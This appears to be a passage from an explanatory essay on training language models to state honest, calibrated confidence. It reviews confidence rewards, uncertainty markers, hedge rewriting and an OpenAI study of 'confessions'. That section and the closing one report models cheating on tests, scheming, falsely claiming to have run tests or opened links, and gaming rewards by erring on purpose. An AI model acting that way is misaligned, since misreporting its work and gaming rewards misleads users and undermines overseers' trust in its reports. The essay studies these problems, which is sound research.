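Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the score. Their model states a confidence q after each answer, and the reward subtracts the squared error of that confidence:

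reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term penalises misstated confidence and is zero when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with the model's chance of being right. The reward therefore encourages the model both to find a better answer and to report honestly how likely that answer is to be right.

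| Stated confidence | Expected reward if p is 60% | Expected reward if p is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Some earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, so a model could get a perfect Brier score by answering "banana" to every question with 0% confidence. That strategy earns nothing under the combined reward for correctness and calibration, while any answer with some chance of being right earns more if the model states its confidence honestly.

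Some proper scoring rules would fail in this role. If the reward used the logarithmic score instead, an answer with an honestly stated confidence of 50% would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could earn more, a reward of zero, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

However, the reward does not teach a model to abstain, because a guess with a 1% chance of being right still earns slightly more than zero on average if the model states 1% confidence.

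### What the reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They also trained a copy with the ordinary reward.

| Results on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
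|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. These figures and its AUROC of 0.50 are what one would expect from a model that states nearly 100% confidence in every answer. The confidence reward removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

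Most of the improvement came from lowering the model's confidence to a realistic average, and a smaller part came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If the newly trained model had stated 62% confidence on every question, its Brier score would have been about 0.24, not much worse than the 0.21 it achieved.

The experiment also compared training with instructions. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even when prompted to skip the analysis. Adding the analysis reduced its error to 0.03 but more than doubled response length, from 113 to 249 tokens.

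Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an algebraically equivalent reward, 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, and found a similar effect. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors they classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. They describe sorting errors both by the stated confidence and by another model's reading of the reasoning, so the exact shares are less certain than the direction of the change.

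They found that the confidence reward left most of the model's internal representations unchanged and mainly affected how the last layers turned them into a confidence score. This supports the idea that a usable confidence signal often exists before training.

### Marking doubt while reasoning

A confidence percentage comes after the model has settled on an answer, when it is too late to look anything up. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning, so that software could respond by running a search. The rewards were:

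| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

These numbers set a threshold, much like a penalty for wrong answers on an exam. An answer with chance p of being right has an expected reward of 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Leaving the marker out gives a higher expected reward only when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. A developer who wanted more caution could raise the threshold by increasing the penalty for unmarked errors.

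Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. In a separate test of the complete search system, the software triggered searches for 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) before training. About 83% of the searches it triggered were for wrong answers, so relatively few were unnecessary.

Accuracy on the six datasets also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this probably doesn't mean the model knew more. Before training, only 59% of its responses ended with the required answer line, and afterwards nearly all did. If the grader counted most responses without that line as wrong, accuracy among responses with it was about 30% before training and 29% after.

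The marker suits problems that a search can solve. It would be less useful for an assistant that can't open a link, unless the software alerts the user when the marker appears. But it puts the warning in a form a program can act on, so nobody has to rely on the model mentioning the problem in its final reply.

### Whether the gains carry over to new subjects

In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler form of training, without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to each confidence value from 0 to 100. The loss is the average squared error over those values, weighted by their probabilities. If a model is equally likely to state 90% or 30% and its answer is wrong, the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.45. Li and colleagues prove that a model minimises its expected loss by putting all the probability on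 the value nearest its true chance of being right. The method requires graded answers, but no labels for the correct confidence.

They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on four other datasets, covering trivia, school maths, questions that need an implicit strategy, and questions that exploit common misconceptions. The next table compares their results with those of Damani and colleagues. It shows expected calibration error before and after training, with a simple average for the datasets not used in training.

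| Model and training | Familiar dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, confidence reward on HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, confidence reward on maths | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConfTuner | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ConfTuner | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B, ConfTuner | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

The two methods used different versions of HotpotQA and different starting models, so the rows can't be used to rank them. With both methods, some of the calibration gain from training on one kind of question carried over to others in every model. Training with the ordinary reward instead raised calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. But even with the two methods, errors on unfamiliar datasets remained large, at 0.13 to 0.25.

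The averages also include cases with no gain, such as Qwen's error on school maths, which stayed at 0.13 after ConfTuner training. The lowest error on unfamiliar subjects after maths training, 0.18, came from a version that had first practised on uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on those subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the version without that practice. Damani and colleagues suspect the extra step made the model forget things it had known.

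ConfTuner's training carried over to a different way of expressing confidence. Li and colleagues trained their models on percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" instead. These ratings still separated right from wrong answers better than the alternatives' ratings did, and only slightly less well than percentages. This is encouraging, since people seldom ask for percentages.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidence was consistent across different answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The trained model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, so it could be highly confident in two contradictory answers. A user who has just rejected one answer has little reason to trust the model's high confidence in a replacement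 if it would have been just as confident in the rejected answer.

### A planned experiment that failed

Positive results are easier to publish, and researchers who try many versions of a method can report only the one that worked. To guard against this, Cacioli (2026) registered a plan for *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, with rules for when to stop, before collecting the evaluation data, and reported that the plan failed.

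Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Cacioli had it answer 2,000 other questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to train the model to state that confidence after a single answer, using only questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers.

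Training lowered the model's AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509, which is practically chance, and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered rules called for stopping after this result.

The filter was meant to protect the model from wrong answers, but it seems to have caused the failure by removing almost every example of when to be unsure. The model had tended to get a question right every time or never, and the filter removed the 893 questions it usually got wrong. Nearly all of the remaining 1,107 examples had a target close to 95%, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% regardless of the question.

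Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan, and this time the AUROC rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets so that they no longer matched the questions, the AUROC stayed at 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practising the format.

The rescued model's confidence estimates are still crude. It stated either 5% or 95% on nearly every question. Its answers at 95% were right 77% of the time and its answers at 5% were right 22%, so both estimates were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points. Accuracy stayed low, at 49.7%. Some of the model's apparent skill at spotting errors could also come from changes in the answers themselves.

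On MMLU, a multiple-choice test not used in training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but a gain in knowledge is unlikely to explain so large an increase. Training had also changed the format of the answers, and Cacioli had to use a different program to read them. The control with shuffled targets doesn't resolve this, because only 66 of its 498 responses were readable.

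"Self-consistency" is also a slightly misleading name for the targets, which count how many of ten answers are right. Counting them requires an answer key, which would not be available when a user asks a new question. Using the key also makes it less surprising that the count predicted correctness almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

The experiment used one small model and one training run, so it is weak evidence about whether larger models would fail in the same way. The lesson about data seems to apply more widely. A developer who filters training conversations to keep only good answers may also remove the honest "I'm not sure" replies that would teach the model when to express doubt.

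### Rewriting an answer to add hedges

Developers can also edit a model's replies without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. Other models estimate how confident an answer sounds, and a curve fitted to graded answers converts that estimate to how often answers that sound like it are right. The software then looks up hedges that convey the corrected level, and an editing model rewrites the answer with them. If answers that sound 90% confident are right only 60% of the time, "Mozart wrote it in 1786" might become "Mozart probably wrote it in 1786".

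Yeh and colleagues treat the confidence in a sentence as a spread of values, because readers disagree about what a hedge means. Readers may take two phrases to mean 70% on average, but largely agree about one and vary widely on the other. The lookup is meant to match both the average and the spread. Their error measure also accounts for agreement, so a false answer gets a worse score if nearly every reader would take it as confident.

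They tested five open models on three question-answering benchmarks and report calibration improvements of up to 58%. That figure is a best case, and it comes from the same kind of questions they used to fit the curve. They also used language models rather than people to estimate how confident a sentence sounds. Terranova and colleagues found that readers of different languages interpret hedges differently, so a developer would need to check the lookup table with its intended users.

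A more basic limit is that the curve raises or lowers confidence without changing how the answers rank by confidence. If a model sounds equally sure of a true date and a false one, both get the same hedge. Separating them requires a better signal, which the method allows. For example, the software can ask the model the same question ten times and use the share of replies that agree.

The benchmarks in this study have short answers, like those used to train the models above, so they don't show whether rewriting suits long replies, where an editor could hedge each claim separately. Developers training a model to hedge this way would need a grader that judges every claim, and the model would have to attach its doubts to the right ones. Guo and colleagues' marker is a step in that direction because it appears at a specific point in the text, though they too graded only a final short answer.

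### Rewarding a separate confession

Confidence training doesn't cover what a model claims about its own actions. A model may be 95% sure that its program works, and be right, while falsely reporting that it ran the tests.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI asked a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after answering. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes anything the model was unsure about. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the original answer.

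The main idea is to reward the answer and the confession separately. If a model cheats on a test and the grader doesn't notice, the model keeps the reward for its answer whether or not it confesses, and confessing earns it another reward for honesty. The approach depends on honesty being the easiest way to earn that second reward, which is plausible when the misbehaviour is blatant but less certain when the model could invent a convincing excuse that the grader can't check.

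OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke hallucination, disobedience, cheating and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, then it did not confess in 22% of those.

The model often confessed even before the special training, which improved its honesty only modestly. The training also reveals misbehaviour without stopping it. A model can't confess to an error it hasn't detected, so the method should work better when a model has skipped a test than when it has given a false birthday with no internal sign of the error.

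A confession would help ordinary users only if a product showed it to them or acted on it. In the newspaper example, the software could prompt the model for a confession after the first summary and withhold the summary if the confession revealed that the model had not opened the link. That would catch the false claim before the user had to complain.

### A reward that spans the correction

Most of these methods could make the first error in an exchange less likely, or at least label it as uncertain. They would reduce repetition after an apology only indirectly, because a model that labels its guesses gives the user less to correct. Li and colleagues also report that more accurate confidence estimates helped their models correct themselves, presumably by helping them identify which answers to revise. But the training scores each answer separately, without comparing what the model promised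 with what it did next.

The closest precedent is *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini models attempt each problem twice, with a standard prompt in between suggesting there might be an error. The reward included a bonus for turning a wrong first answer into a right one, and the models became better at correcting themselves in maths and coding. But because the grader scored only the answers, a failed second attempt would have received the same reward whether the model had promised a correction or warned that it might fail again.

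None of the 2025 and 2026 training studies described here used a reward that covered both an apology and the next attempt. Instructions helped somewhat in the additions to Codex and in the small test that required models to discard their earlier assumptions, but neither case measured whether an assurance turned out to be true.

Such training could use the reward from Damani and colleagues, with a grader treating "Here is the corrected total" as a stated confidence of 100% in the second answer. With this confidence, q, at 1 and a probability p that the answer is correct, the expected reward is p² − (1 − p)², or 2p − 1.

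| Chance that the second answer is right | Reward with a firm assurance | Reward with honest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5% | −0.90 | 0.0025 |

A model that can easily fix a sum would lose almost nothing by giving a firm assurance, but one that still can't open the link would lose heavily by claiming to have read the page. It would do much better to admit that its new summary is a guess. A penalty for false claims about access would still be necessary, because the model could guess correctly from the web address.

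In some training conversations, the user should object to a right answer, or the model could learn to earn rewards by always giving way. In others, a second attempt should be impossible to get right, because the file is missing or the problem has no solution. Admitting this would have to earn a clearly higher reward than guessing again, which the formula alone does not guarantee. The first answer must also count for enough that the model can't gain by getting it wrong on purpose and then correcting it for a bonus.
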